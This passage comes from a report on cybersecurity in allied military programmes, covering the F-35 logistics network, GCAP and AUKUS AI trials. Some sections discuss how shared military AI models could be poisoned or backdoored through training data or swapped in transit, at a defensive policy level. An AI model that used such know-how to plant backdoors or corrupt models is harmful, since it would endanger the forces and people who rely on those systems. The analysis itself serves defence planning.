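In the last phase, the researchers studied how to use their tools on small ground robots, military trucks, ships' control systems, networked weapons and satellites. DARPA reports later successes with satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, though its case study gives no test results for them. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* cites a clause in a defence authorisation act in which Congress directed the Pentagon to study methods from HACMS and similar programmes. Fisher and colleagues had hoped in 2017 for a contract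 requirement, a much stronger step than a study.

The cost figures from HACMS date from a time when specialists wrote proofs largely by hand. By 2026 AI systems could write long machine-checked proofs. They suit this work because a program checks whether each proof is valid, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. If AI had done all the proof work on seL4, the 13 person-years would have shrunk to about two, plus the time people spent writing and reviewing the specification. This is a best-case estimate, not a saving measured on a weapon.

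Making proofs easier to produce would be especially valuable against attackers who use AI to search for flaws, because no tool can find an input that breaks a proved property while the assumptions hold. Attackers would have to look for false assumptions in drivers, chips and specifications. AI can also help to write a specification, but a proof checker cannot verify that the specification describes what the crew needs. The geofence violation and the crashing ground vehicle both came from this kind of specification mistake, and an easier proof of the same specification would not have prevented either.

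## The F-35 and its shared logistics network

The countries that fly the F-35 fighter share computers on the ground, so no single air force can decide which computers exchange data, as the engineers who rebuilt the helicopter could. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of its fiscal 2025 report, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin had delivered 812 F-35s to the US armed forces by September 2025. Partner nations and other foreign buyers fly hundreds more.

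The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) is the largest of the shared systems. Crews use its more than 65 applications to plan missions, order spare parts, look up repair instructions and record their work. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) cites a Pentagon official who counted ALIS as one of the F-35's three major components, along with the airframe and the engine. The Pentagon is gradually replacing it with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN).

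The jet also depends on laboratories that prepare its mission data, which includes details of enemy air defences. An attacker who corrupted this data could mislead a pilot without touching the aircraft's own software. Simulators run a digital copy of the aircraft for testing and training, and a long chain of suppliers makes and repairs its parts.

### From a squadron to the central server and back

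If a mechanic in a partner nation's squadron replaces a worn pump that has an electronic record of its history and remaining hours, F-35 policy requires such records to be complete in ALIS before the jet flies. GAO describes the equipment that collects maintenance data and passes it on. The last column of this table contains inferences from the inputs each part of the network accepts, not reported flaws.

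| Equipment | What it does | Possible entry point |
|---|---|---|
| Portable memory device, or "brick" | Carries mission plans to the jet and flight and maintenance data back | Tampering on the ground |
| Reader | Moves maintenance data from the brick to the squadron's server | A malicious file on the brick |
| Maintenance laptop | Shows repair instructions and records work | An infected laptop or stolen login |
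| Squadron server | Supports flying, maintenance and training at one base | An administrator's account, or an Internet link from a remote base |
| National server | Links a country's squadrons to the central server and distributes software to them | Either of those connections |
| Central server | Processes and stores data from the whole fleet | Lockheed's networks and staff |

A mechanic enters an F-35 pump's record on a laptop, and the squadron server stores it. A national server forwards the data to the central server, which Lockheed owns. GAO counted only one central server in 2019. The data then go to Lockheed's worldwide support system, where specialists look for parts that wear out too soon.

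An update to the maintenance software travels the other way, from Lockheed through the central and national servers to the squadron. The F-35 Joint Program Office, which runs the programme, can try a release on a few machines first. In 2021 it loaded a delayed update onto the US national server and one unit at Nellis Air Force Base before releasing it to the fleet. But if an attacker altered an update inside the developer's systems, it could be sent out through a channel that every squadron trusts. The 2021 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* warned that testing those development systems would become more important as updates became more frequent.

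False maintenance records could also keep jets on the ground, as ordinary record errors already do. Of 263 spare parts that one base received in June 2018, 213 had no electronic record. Another base lost 9,262 hours in a year, or 9% of its possible flying time, to unresolved ALIS problems, mostly missing or wrong records.

Commanders often overrode ALIS and flew the jets anyway, which would make sabotage by false alarm less effective. But users told GAO that people who keep overriding ALIS may ignore a real warning. GAO's earlier audit had found that operators ignored an intrusion alarm because it was always red. Some squadrons kept their own spreadsheets because they distrusted ALIS. These are useful if the network fails, but they give attackers more places to steal data from.

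### Automated analysis and AI

ALIS mostly does ordinary software work, such as storing records, ordering parts and checking whether a repair is overdue. The press sometimes calls it an AI system, as Gizmodo's *AI Has Enshittified America's Advanced Stealth Fighter* does. A 2003 Lockheed Martin briefing lists rules for particular systems, tailored algorithms and "model-based reasoning" as the planned methods for diagnosing faults. Model-based reasoning usually means comparing a part's readings with an engineer's description of how it should behave. These methods automate analysis, but none of them requires a model trained on data, though later versions of ALIS may differ from the 2003 plan.

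Lockheed Martin has since brought machine learning into its logistics business. *AI-Powered Sustainment* describes the company's machine-learning models, which forecast demand for parts from sensor readings and the kinds of mission flown. If such a model learned from F-35 records, false entries could poison its training data and leave a base short of parts.

A clearer case is Project Overwatch, a flight test that Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February. An AI model on an F-35 produced its own combat identification, a judgement of what a detected object is, and showed it on the pilot's display. Lockheed called this the first such use of a tactical AI model in flight. The pilot still makes the final decision. The Jerusalem Post's sources did not know how long it would take to equip the fleet.

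According to Army Recognition's *U.S. Tests AI Integration on F-35 Fighters to Enhance Targeting*, the AI is meant to recognise enemy transmitters faster, and the test included a software update within the same mission cycle. An enemy controls its own radars and could vary their signals to confuse the model. Quick updates would help engineers correct such errors, but would leave less time to check each new version for tampering. The F-35 cyber tests that DOT&E has described publicly covered ordinary software and electronics, and none involved an attack on a learned model.

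### A filter for national data

A jet's data can reveal details of its missions as well as the condition of its parts. The August 2018 TWZ article *Foreign F-35 Users Spend Millions* lists flight paths, video, communications and the positions of friendly and enemy radars among the information that crews may retrieve after a mission. Partners worried that ALIS would show the US military and Lockheed when and where their jets flew. They also had to trust the security of Lockheed and its many subcontractors, and hackers had already stolen F-35 data from one in Australia.

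Australia's defence ministry reviewed the security of ALIS data in 2013. The Pentagon did not classify the partners' lack of control as a deficiency until December 2016, when it put the problem in its most serious category. In June 2019 Defense News published extracts from internal Pentagon documents, which stated that at least two unnamed countries had threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data to the United States.

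Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who had run the programme since 2017, denied it. "No one ever said those words to me," he told Defense News. Both accounts could be true if the countries made their threats before Winter took over or to someone else. The underlying complaint was real, because the partners paid to fix it. In August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed a $26 million contract, funded entirely by the partners, to build a filter called Sovereign Data Management.

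The filter lets a country review messages before they leave and block those it does not want to share. By June 2019 Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy had it. Lockheed planned a version for 2020 that would separate the parts of each message a country could release from the rest. A squadron could then report the hours of wear on the pump and withhold the location of the flights.

Lockheed uses the data to predict failures and supply spares, so a country that blocks too much of it may have to carry out extra inspections and wait longer for parts. The filter also met only part of the partners' demand. The internal documents describe partners who wanted to inspect information entering their countries as well as leaving, but the Pentagon's contract notice presents the filter as a way to prevent data loss. A filter on outgoing messages limits what a thief at the central server can collect, but does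 not stop a corrupted update sent from that server.

### Dependence on American updates

Partners also fear that the flow of software and data from the United States could stop. In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said on a podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking a phone means removing the maker's restrictions so that it accepts unapproved software. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, notes that Tuinman gave no details and may have been speaking figuratively. His remark is therefore not evidence that Dutch engineers have found a usable flaw.

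Besides changing the software, a country acting alone would need spare parts and fresh mission data. Without that data, its pilots would be easier to detect and shoot down. Trevithick calls rumours of a hidden American "kill switch" completely unsubstantiated and argues that the United States would not need one, because jets without parts would soon stop flying. Software restrictions can also protect the jets from attack, because a country that removed the checks blocking its own updates would need new checks to block an enemy's.

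In *Jailbreaking the F-35 Fighter Jet*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that buyers of the jet depend on the United States to maintain its software, and he linked this worry to a broader unease about relying on Washington. Tuinman was less alarmed than the headlines suggested and said the F-35 was better than other fighters even without updates. That is plausible for a while, but mission data go out of date as an enemy moves or changes its radars.

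Israel has more independence than any other foreign operator. It is the only country known to have negotiated the right to install its own software and to operate outside ALIS and ODIN. It can also carry out major maintenance itself, but it still buys American help. In a contracting notice, the F-35 Joint Program Office announced plans to hire Lockheed to support Israel's ODIN upgrades from fiscal 2027 and maintain its "Virtual Private ALIS Cloud" server, with on-site support and dedicated contractor staff. Israel's independence gives it a way to keep flying if the shared network fails, but Lockheed's staff and software remain entry points for attackers.

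The dependence is likely to last. *US and Lockheed Martin set out 10-year framework for F-35 production* (Singsit, 2026) describes a proposal from October covering the production and support of 850 American jets. It would keep Lockheed at the centre of the system for another decade.

### What the cyber tests covered

The team that tests the F-35's cybersecurity has members from the United States, Britain and Australia. It planned nine test events for fiscal 2025 but carried out three, and the rest were postponed to fiscal 2026. DOT&E attributes the shortfall mainly to a large loss of staff from the team, but also to the Joint Program Office's funding priorities.

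This was not the first postponement. The fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists work on several parts of the system:

| What testers examined | Progress |
|---|---|
| Repair of used parts | Completed the assessment in fiscal 2024 and delivered the report in fiscal 2025 |
| US mission-data laboratory | Began two assessments in fiscal 2024, with more work due in 2025 |
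| Data link between F-35s | Tried in fiscal 2024 but could not finish because of the condition of the test equipment |
| Radar, a message protocol and a bomb's interfaces | Postponed from fiscal 2024 to 2025 |

The aircraft available for cyber tests were permanently grounded. Engineers also used them to develop software, so testers had to avoid attacks that might disrupt that work. Tests on a grounded jet can reveal a flaw in a computer, but they are a poor guide to what a pilot would experience if the computer failed in combat. The Joint Program Office set aside a retired test aircraft, AF-3, for more aggressive testing. It had planned to provide the jet in fiscal 2025, then moved the date to between October and December 2025.

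Simulators could supply some of the missing evidence by reproducing the effects of an attack during a practice mission. DOT&E has recommended this every year since fiscal 2022. But the main simulator had 65 known deficiencies when the programme accepted it for operational testing in September 2023, according to the fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*.

The tests that did take place in fiscal 2025 found new cyber deficiencies, although DOT&E credits the programme with progress in fixing many older ones. That is an improvement on fiscal 2021, when tests showed that some known vulnerabilities were still in the system. The Joint Program Office gave a more positive account in early 2025, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report* that it had conducted "successful cybersecurity tests" on ALIS and ODIN and hardened their equipment. The statement does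 not make clear whether "successful" meant that the systems resisted attack or that the testers found something to fix.

With six of nine tests missing, the number of new deficiencies would be a poor measure of security even if DOT&E published it, because fewer tests find fewer flaws. Outsiders can conclude only that the programme repairs some of the flaws testers find and that testers have not yet examined everything they intended to.

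### Repaired parts and a slow risk assessment

Many of the jet's electronic devices are line-replaceable units, boxes that a crew can remove and replace at the base. A faulty box goes to a repair shop and may return to the pool of spares. Someone who tampered with it there could get malicious hardware or software into an aircraft without going near the airfield. DOT&E says these refurbishment practices are of high interest to the Pentagon. The cyber team examined them in fiscal 2024, but DOT&E has not published the findings.

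The shortage of parts makes this entry point harder to close. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time US jets could fly at least one kind of mission fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. DOT&E's analysis suggests that more spares, new or repaired, would help most in the near term. Sending more boxes through repair shops would keep more jets flying but also require more checks.

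A reliable record of who has held a part is one of the main defences against tampering, and gaps in F-35 records weaken it. D'Urso (2026), in *Pentagon Still Cannot Account for Billions of Dollars in F-35 Spare Parts*, describes a GAO finding from November that more than 17,000 parts, worth at least $1.3 billion, were missing from official records, which makes them difficult to check. They were missing because the government and contractors had failed to reconcile their inventories, and the finding is not evidence of sabotage.

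The programme is carrying out a mission-based cyber risk assessment in two phases to decide which parts of the aircraft to test first. The first phase began between July and September 2022 and the second two years later. Testers also took part in a risk assessment of selected flight-management and mission systems on a newer jet from production Lot 18, intended to set priorities for future tests.

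DOT&E described the first phase as close to completion in both its fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 reports. An assessment that takes more than three years can easily become outdated as the aircraft changes. In that time, Lockheed began delivering jets with new main computers, memory and cockpit displays, and testers had to choose their targets without the finished ranking.

### One standard and one target

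Central control has security benefits. A single fix from Lockheed can correct a flaw for every operator, and specialists can watch for the same suspicious pattern across the fleet. A small air force doesn't have to build its own logistics system or find enough experts to defend it.

Sharing a server can make a breach less likely but expose more countries to it. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten countries share a server with a 1% chance of a serious breach each year. If they ran separate servers with fewer experts on each, each server might have a 3% chance. The chance of at least one breach would then be 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰), and an average of 0.3 countries a year would suffer one, compared with 0.1 under the shared system if every breach reached all ten. But a single breach of the shared server could affect all ten countries at once, while ten independent breaches in the same year would be almost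 impossible.

An alliance may reasonably accept more small failures to avoid one that grounds every member's fleet. But separate servers help less if they run the same software, because one flaw could give an attacker access to all of them. The F-35's national servers do run the same software. They let each country filter data, but they do not protect it from a defect that ALIS distributes to every country.

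Central fixes have also reached units more slowly than promised. A major ALIS release that addressed critical cybersecurity problems began reaching units in June 2024, and the programme expected to finish installing it everywhere between July and November 2025. On that schedule, the last squadron would have run the older software for 13 to 17 months after the first squadron received the fix.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026) describes ODIN as a combination of smaller Lockheed hardware and government-written software, which should give the Pentagon more control. The F-35 Joint Program Office had installed the first 14 sets of hardware by January 2022. But the new hardware can run the old ALIS software, and the programme is moving ALIS functions to ODIN in stages. DOT&E wants engineers to fix known flaws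 and confirm the fixes in ALIS before moving the software to ODIN.

The programme planned a new ODIN release every six months, each taking 18 months to develop, so about three would be in progress at any time. DOT&E warned that frequent updates were already straining the cyber test teams and that some software would reach units without full testing. Faster updates fix known flaws sooner but may introduce new ones, and a shared network distributes the new flaws as well as the fixes.

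The damage a central failure could do depends on how long squadrons can fly without the network. In December 2019 the Pentagon still did not know how long that was. Its operational test office, DOT&E, later called for a 30-day demonstration of operations without the squadron server. Testers disconnected that server from the flight line in August 2023 and from the national server in July and August 2024. DOT&E called the exercise limited, was still analysing the data when it wrote its 2024 report, and gave no results in the next one. The F-35 programme had scheduled improvements to disconnected operations for an early 2026 release of ODIN, its newer logistics system.

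## Joint development in the Global Combat Air Programme and AUKUS

Most countries that fly the F-35 depend on the United States for its software and updates. Britain, Italy and Japan jointly own their next fighter project, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which they launched in 2022. They want the aircraft in service in 2035. Joint ownership gives each country a say in the design, but it also puts secret work on computers in three countries with different security rules, years before the aircraft flies.

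AUKUS, a partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, raises a similar problem with AI. Its first pillar concerns nuclear-powered submarines. Under its second, the partners develop other military technology, and they have already exchanged trained AI models and run them on each other's drones.

### Who controls the fighter's design

Edgewing's *The ABC of the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP)* (2026) describes the roles of the organisations in the programme. Britain's BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement each own a third of Edgewing, which is based in Reading, England. Edgewing is the aircraft's design authority, responsible for the design and later changes to it. According to its *Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) marks major milestone* (2025), Edgewing will keep that role for the life of the aircraft, probably beyond 2070. Its customer is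 the GCAP Agency, which acts for the three countries' defence ministries.

Many other companies need access to parts of the design. Airforce Technology reports that Edgewing will subcontract manufacture and final assembly to BAE Systems, Leonardo, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and their suppliers. Leonardo, Mitsubishi Electric and Italy's ELT Group are developing the sensors and communications. Rolls-Royce, IHI and Avio Aero are developing the engine.

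Until April 2026, this work ran under three national contracts. Janes describes a £686 million award that month as the first to the joint company, Edgewing. *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026) reports that an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion followed in July. As the single design authority, Edgewing should be able to correct a flaw for every nation, much as Lockheed can on the F-35.

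Edgewing's authority covers the aircraft but not everything that exchanges data with it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FCAS Digital Strategy* covers the Future Combat Air System, Britain's name for the fighter together with its drones, weapons and networks. The ministry plans a separate Digital Design Authority with the other nations to coordinate data structures. It will have to work alongside Edgewing and the authority responsible for airworthiness. A maintenance database that sends data to the jet could end up outside the responsibility of all three, much as the hypothetical robot described by Kapusta and colleagues passed two reviews that each left out attacks on its model.

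### What crosses the borders

The British strategy describes a common "GCAP Digital Ecosystem" of software, data, hardware and people, surrounded by separate British, Italian and Japanese operating environments. Engineers will meet in shared online workspaces that handle several levels of secrecy. A "digital thread" will link the records of each part from its first computer model through testing and manufacture to repair.

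If an engineer in Nagoya changes the weight of a sensor, the new figure should appear at once in the tools of colleagues in Turin and Lancashire, and later in the repair instructions. This avoids the errors people make when copying figures by hand. But if an attacker entered a false figure in Nagoya, it would spread the same way, and the other tools would treat it as correct.

The routes in this table follow from the British strategy and Edgewing's division of work. The dangers are inferences from those routes, not reported attacks.

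| What is shared | Likely route | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Between Edgewing, the national companies and their suppliers | Theft, or a false figure that other tools copy |
| Code | From its developers through shared test systems to each air force | A hidden change in a trusted update |
| AI models | Not yet public; Britain expects to train models at every level of secrecy | Poisoned training data or a substituted model |
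| Mission data | Out of each national environment, as far as that nation allows | Theft of tactics, or false information about enemy defences |

The ministry writes that the system's "large attack surface" makes it a valuable target and that a compromise could be catastrophic. It mentions zero trust and limits on each user's access as possible defences for the shared workspaces, but leaves the choice of methods to a separate plan. It also wants Britain to keep control of its own data, which will limit how much the three nations can pool.

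Fast updates will make the defences harder to design. The ministry wants to update the system in hours and days instead of weeks and months, but officials working on one American weapon told GAO that fully testing a security update could take months. Automated tests could close much of that gap. They would also be a target, because an attacker who controlled them could approve a bad update for three air forces within hours.

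The volume of data creates another exposure. The strategy gives petabytes per aircraft per flight as an example. A 10-gigabit-per-second link would take more than nine days to send one petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800,000 seconds), so software on the aircraft will have to select the valuable data in flight. If a learned model does this, an enemy who understood its selection criteria could try to appear unimportant by those criteria.

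The number of suppliers will also grow. Edgewing's Forge project is meant to bring in five to ten digital technology partners a year, with full operations in all three countries from January 2027. At that rate, 40 to 80 would have joined by the start of 2035. Forge invites proposals for "secure, frictionless collaboration" across companies, nations and levels of secrecy. Some of the present friction comes from security checks, so those proposals will need careful testing. Edgewing also wants a live view of its suppliers' performance, which could help it spot trouble early if it includes security.

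More nations may join. *New British prime minister gains early defense win* (Young, Hepher and Plucinska, 2026) reports that Canada became the first observer in July, without any financial commitment. UK Defence Journal quotes the British minister Lord Coaker as saying that the three partners will decide jointly on any others. If three nations each send data directly to the other two, they have six one-way routes to protect (3 × 2), and a fourth full partner would raise that to 12 (4 × 3). A shared data store needs fewer routes but puts more data in one place.

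### Models that change hands

The first AUKUS AI trial took place in southern England in April 2023 and involved more than 70 people. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), the three nations jointly built models to recognise military vehicles and flew them on a British and an Australian type of drone. The targets included a Challenger 2 tank and an old Eastern Bloc troop carrier. The teams then added new targets, retrained the models, some in flight, and sent the updated versions to their partners. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) also describes the exchange of models and the retraining in flight as world firsts.

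A new version of a model normally passes through a developer, a test team and an update server before it reaches a drone. Retraining during a mission shortens this process and moves some of the steps to the battlefield. An attacker could target points that include the new images, their labels, the link that carries the updated model and the software that installs it. Neither a digital signature nor a checksum would prove that the partner trained the model on data free of tampering.

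Pooling training data dilutes an attack but also spreads it. If three nations each contribute 10,000 images and an attacker alters 100 of one nation's, the altered images make up 1% of that nation's data but only 0.33% of the joint set. A backdoor may therefore be less likely to take hold, but if it does, it will be on all three nations' drones instead of one nation's.

The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) describes a second trial, held in South Australia in late 2023, in which unarmed British and American ground vehicles practised missions such as long-range strikes. Australian scientists used electronic warfare and lasers against the vehicles and interfered with their navigation. According to the UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, the aim was to find and fix vulnerabilities in the vehicles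 and their sensors.

These attacks are realistic, but they target sensors and radio links and would also disrupt a vehicle with no learned model. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's lead official for trusted AI, also spoke of "rigorous red teaming of our autonomous and AI systems". Neither government has described an attempt to poison the training data, steal a model or fool one with a pattern, and neither has published how often the vehicles failed.

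The third trial was part of Project Convergence, an American-led military experiment. Drones from each nation shared airspace while a joint team retrained their AI and loaded it onto them, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. The nations' systems exchanged control as well as data, so a stolen partner login that once exposed video might now let an attacker direct another country's drone. The strikes were simulated, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), although the British announcement describes destroying targets.

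Sablon told the Australian department that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its AI solely on American operational data. A model trained only on images of tanks in the deserts of the American south-west may miss a tank in a wet English field, and more varied images should reduce such errors. The benefit depends on whether each partner can trust images it did not collect.

Together the trials show that three countries can exchange models, retrain them quickly and run them on different aircraft. The governments gave no detection rates, false alarm rates or retraining times, so outsiders cannot judge how well the models performed or check the British claim of "significant improvements" since the first trial.

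The experiments have since moved to sea. Singsit (2026), in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, reports a demonstration of crewed and autonomous systems in October. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) describes software shown there that lets underwater drones divide up tasks with less direction from commanders when communications are poor. Such drones are less vulnerable to losing a command link but rely more on messages from one another.

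*Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a policy brief from the Australian think tank ASPI, argues that successful experiments do not by themselves get equipment to soldiers. It recommends that the partners judge success by performance against agreed requirements and by how long equipment takes to field. Resistance to attack could be one of those requirements. If the partners address it only after the experiments, they may repeat the mistake of the American weapon contracts that omitted security.

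### Four sets of rules

A company's security duties depend on which government it works for. The Pentagon uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, Level 2 has 110 taken from a NIST standard for sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 3 adds 24 more. The Pentagon began writing CMMC into new contracts in November 2025. It relied mostly on self-assessment at first and scheduled wider use of independent Level 2 audits from November 2026. Foreign suppliers that handle the Pentagon's information under these contracts must also comply.

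| Country | Clearances | Checks on suppliers | Reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Government vets people and approves companies for classified work | CMMC: self-assessment, independent audit or government audit, by level | Within 72 hours of discovery |
| Britain | Government vets people and approves sites for classified work | Defence Standard 05-138, with four levels; independent certification scheme since 2025 | Immediately, even if the supplier only suspects an incident |
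| Japan | 2013 secrecy law covers defence secrets; 2025 law extends vetting in industry | Defence ministry's industrial standard, in contracts since fiscal 2023 | At once with the known facts, details later |
| Italy | Separate security clearances for people and companies | Clearance checks, plus cyber rules for organisations the state deems critical | Within one or six hours for those organisations, by severity |

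Japan has changed its secrecy laws the most. Its 2013 law on state secrets covers defence and diplomacy, and nearly all the people vetted under it were officials. A second law, in force since May 2025, protects sensitive information about infrastructure and supply chains. It lets the government vet employees of private companies, with their consent, for a clearance that lasts up to ten years. The 2013 law still covers a fighter's military secrets, but the new law gives Japan a larger pool of vetted people in industry and a clearance system its partners will find more familiar.

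Differences in reporting rules could matter within hours of an attack. An Italian company on the critical list would have one hour to report a serious breach, and an American contractor would have 72. British and Japanese companies would have to report immediately. Each company would report to its own authorities or customers, so a partner nation might learn of the breach later, and only if the first government chose to pass it on.

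Some security rules have converged. Japan signed agreements on protecting shared secrets with Britain in 2013 and Italy in 2016. It also based its industrial standard on the same NIST document as CMMC Level 2, so a Japanese company that meets one standard already meets many of the other's requirements. But passing a Japanese audit does not earn the company a CMMC certificate. A CMMC certificate covers the computers that handle the Pentagon's information, which may not be the ones a company uses for its GCAP work.

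American export controls affect partners in the two programmes differently. The main rules for weapons technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, restrict technical drawings and data as well as hardware. Since September 2024, approved organisations in Australia and Britain have been able to exchange many controlled items with the United States and each other without individual licences, though some technologies are excluded. Italy and Japan have no such exemption. A British engineer working on both programmes might lawfully send an American drawing to an approved colleague in Australia but need the US government's permission to show it to a colleague in Japan.

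### Breaches in Australia and Japan

The 2016 theft from an Australian subcontractor illustrates the limits of such rules. Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, described it at a conference in October 2017. The subcontractor was an aerospace engineering firm of about 50 people, four tiers down the contracting chain from the defence department. The one person who ran its computers had been in the job for nine months.

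The attackers got in around July 2016 through a helpdesk website that had gone a year without a security fix. Investigators also found default passwords on internet-facing services and the same administrator password used across the company's machines. The attackers took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport, a guided-bomb kit and several Australian naval vessels. The agency learned of the breach in November.

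Much of this data was under American export controls, which forbade the company to send it to unapproved foreigners but did not protect it from theft. The Australian government said the data was commercially sensitive but not classified. Christopher Pyne, then minister for defence industry, said he did not know who was responsible and denied that the government was to blame for a small company's lax security. Day-to-day upkeep was the company's job, but a government can decide what its contractors must prove before they receive such data, and a competent audit would have caught a default password.

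Larger organisations have also failed to keep attackers out. In *China hacked Japan's sensitive defense networks, officials say* (2023), The Washington Post's Ellen Nakashima reported that the US National Security Agency discovered Chinese military hackers in Japan's most sensitive defence computer systems in 2020. Former American officials told her that the hackers had deep and lasting access and sought plans, details of capabilities and assessments of military weaknesses.

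Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Hirokazu Matsuno, responded that the government had not confirmed any leak of security information, but he did not directly deny an intrusion. Both accounts could be true, because investigators can find an intruder without determining what the intruder copied. The American account comes largely from unnamed officials, and neither government has published technical evidence.

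Mitsubishi Electric, which now helps to develop the GCAP fighter's sensors, disclosed in January 2020 that it had been breached the previous year. Japanese newspapers linked the breach to Chinese hackers. The company first said that no sensitive defence information had leaked, then reported in February that some might have. In December 2021 Japan's defence ministry concluded that 59 of the files involved could affect national security.

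These cases involved stolen documents and ordinary networks, and none is known to have involved an attack on an AI model. But the same access could have let an intruder copy a model or its training images if the networks had held them.

### The weakest-partner sum

Suppose three nations hold the same secret designs. Two have a 2% chance of a serious breach each year and the third has a 10% chance. These are invented figures, not estimates for any real country. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is:

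1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90) = 13.6%

If the third nation lowers its chance to 2%, the result falls by more than half:

1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98) = 5.9%

Spending on the two stronger nations would achieve much less. Halving each one's chance of a breach, to 1%, would leave the total at 11.8%. Even if neither could be breached, the total would still be 10%. A well-defended partner may therefore protect its own secrets best by paying for another country's security.

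Breaches at the three partners are probably not independent, though. The partners may run the same software and use the same suppliers, and one hostile intelligence service may target all three. An attacker can also use passwords stolen from one partner to break into another. In the extreme case, every attack that succeeds against a strong partner also succeeds against the other two. The chance of at least one breach then falls to 10%, but the chance that all three suffer a breach in the same year rises from 0.004% (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.10), or one in 25,000, to 2%, or one in 50.

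If an attacker steals a design that all three partners hold, breaching one partner does as much harm as breaching all three. Sabotage does much less harm when it reaches only one partner, because the other two still have clean copies and can help that partner recover.

Separating the data limits what a single breach gives away. Suppose 10% of the design has to be available everywhere, and each nation keeps a different 30% to itself. An intruder in one country then gets 40% of the design instead of all of it. With the original chances of 2, 2 and 10%, the average share exposed each year falls from 13.6% to about 5.6%:

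(0.10 × 13.6%) + 0.30 × (2% + 2% + 10%) = 5.6%

That is about as good as bringing the weakest partner up to standard, and the partners could do both. This calculation assumes that every part of the design is equally valuable, which is unrealistic. The common 10% would include the connections between parts, and those may reveal a lot about the rest.

Separation also means that engineers who cannot see a neighbouring part may discover late that it does not fit theirs, which is the kind of error the digital thread is supposed to prevent. Like the F-35's data filter, separation does not stop a corrupted update, or a poisoned model that one partner passes to the others.

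### How cooperation can improve security

The Japanese case is also the best argument for working together. According to Nakashima, Japan learned of the intrusion because the United States found it and sent the head of the National Security Agency and a senior White House official to Tokyo to warn the government. Had Japan been working alone, the hackers might have gone undetected for longer.

Partners can also supply more testers. The scientists who attacked the ground vehicles in South Australia had not built them, so they were less likely to share the makers' assumptions. If each of three national teams has an independent 50% chance of finding a particular flaw, at least one will find it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The chance is lower if the teams have the same training and tools, because they will miss many of the same flaws, so the partners gain most if their teams work differently.

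Access to shared technology gives governments a reason to raise their standards. Nakashima reports that American officials still found Japan's progress too slow in late 2021, and that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told Tokyo that weak networks could hold back closer data-sharing. Japan's new industrial standard appeared the following April and its wider clearance law took effect in 2025, though Japan also had other reasons to act, including its own experience of cyber-attacks.

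This pressure works only while the other partners still have something to withhold. The United States could slow the flow of data to Japan because it owned the data. In GCAP, the three nations own Edgewing equally and need each other's work to meet the 2035 target date, so cutting off a careless partner would also delay the other two. They have more to gain from agreeing on audits and incident warnings now, during detailed design, than from trying to impose them once the drawings have spread through the supply chain.

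## Coalition command networks

The partners in the GCAP fighter have years to agree on how their computers will exchange secret information, but a wartime coalition may have only weeks, and countries may join or leave it during the fighting. Under Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the United States plans to link its armed forces' command and control systems to each other and to those of allies. These systems are the software and networks through which commanders see the battlefield and give orders.

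In military usage, "joint" means several services of one country and "combined" means several countries. The Pentagon added "Combined" to the name JADC2 in 2023. *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials* (Demarest, 2023) quotes an official who wanted to signal that American forces always fight alongside allies. The strategy's ideal is for every approved partner to see and act on the data in every other partner's command system. The Pentagon's Inspector General examines how close the Pentagon has come to this ideal in *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (DoD OIG, 2025).

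### What separate networks protect and cost

The Pentagon still shares secrets with allies through many separate networks, often with one partner on each. Someone who steals a login to a US-Japanese network can't use it to read Australian reports on a different network. Keeping the networks separate also prevents some accidents, because an officer can't email a document to a country that isn't on the network.

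Separate networks cause delay and duplication. An operator may have to read a report on one screen and retype it on another. If that takes 15 minutes and the report concerns a missile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be 10 kilometres from the reported position when the report arrives. AFCEA's *A New Vision for Mission Partner Networking* quotes Lt. Col. David Courter of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, complaining in June 2026 of 11 separate secret networks on the Hawaiian island of Oahu alone, plus five versions of an older system for sharing with partners.

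Stanton (2026) testified to a Senate subcommittee, as head of both the Defense Information Systems Agency and the Pentagon's cyber defence command, that building a new network for a mission can take months (*Statement for the Record*). Planners can't build a network for every possible coalition in advance, because ten possible partners could form 1,023 different coalitions with the United States (2¹⁰ − 1).

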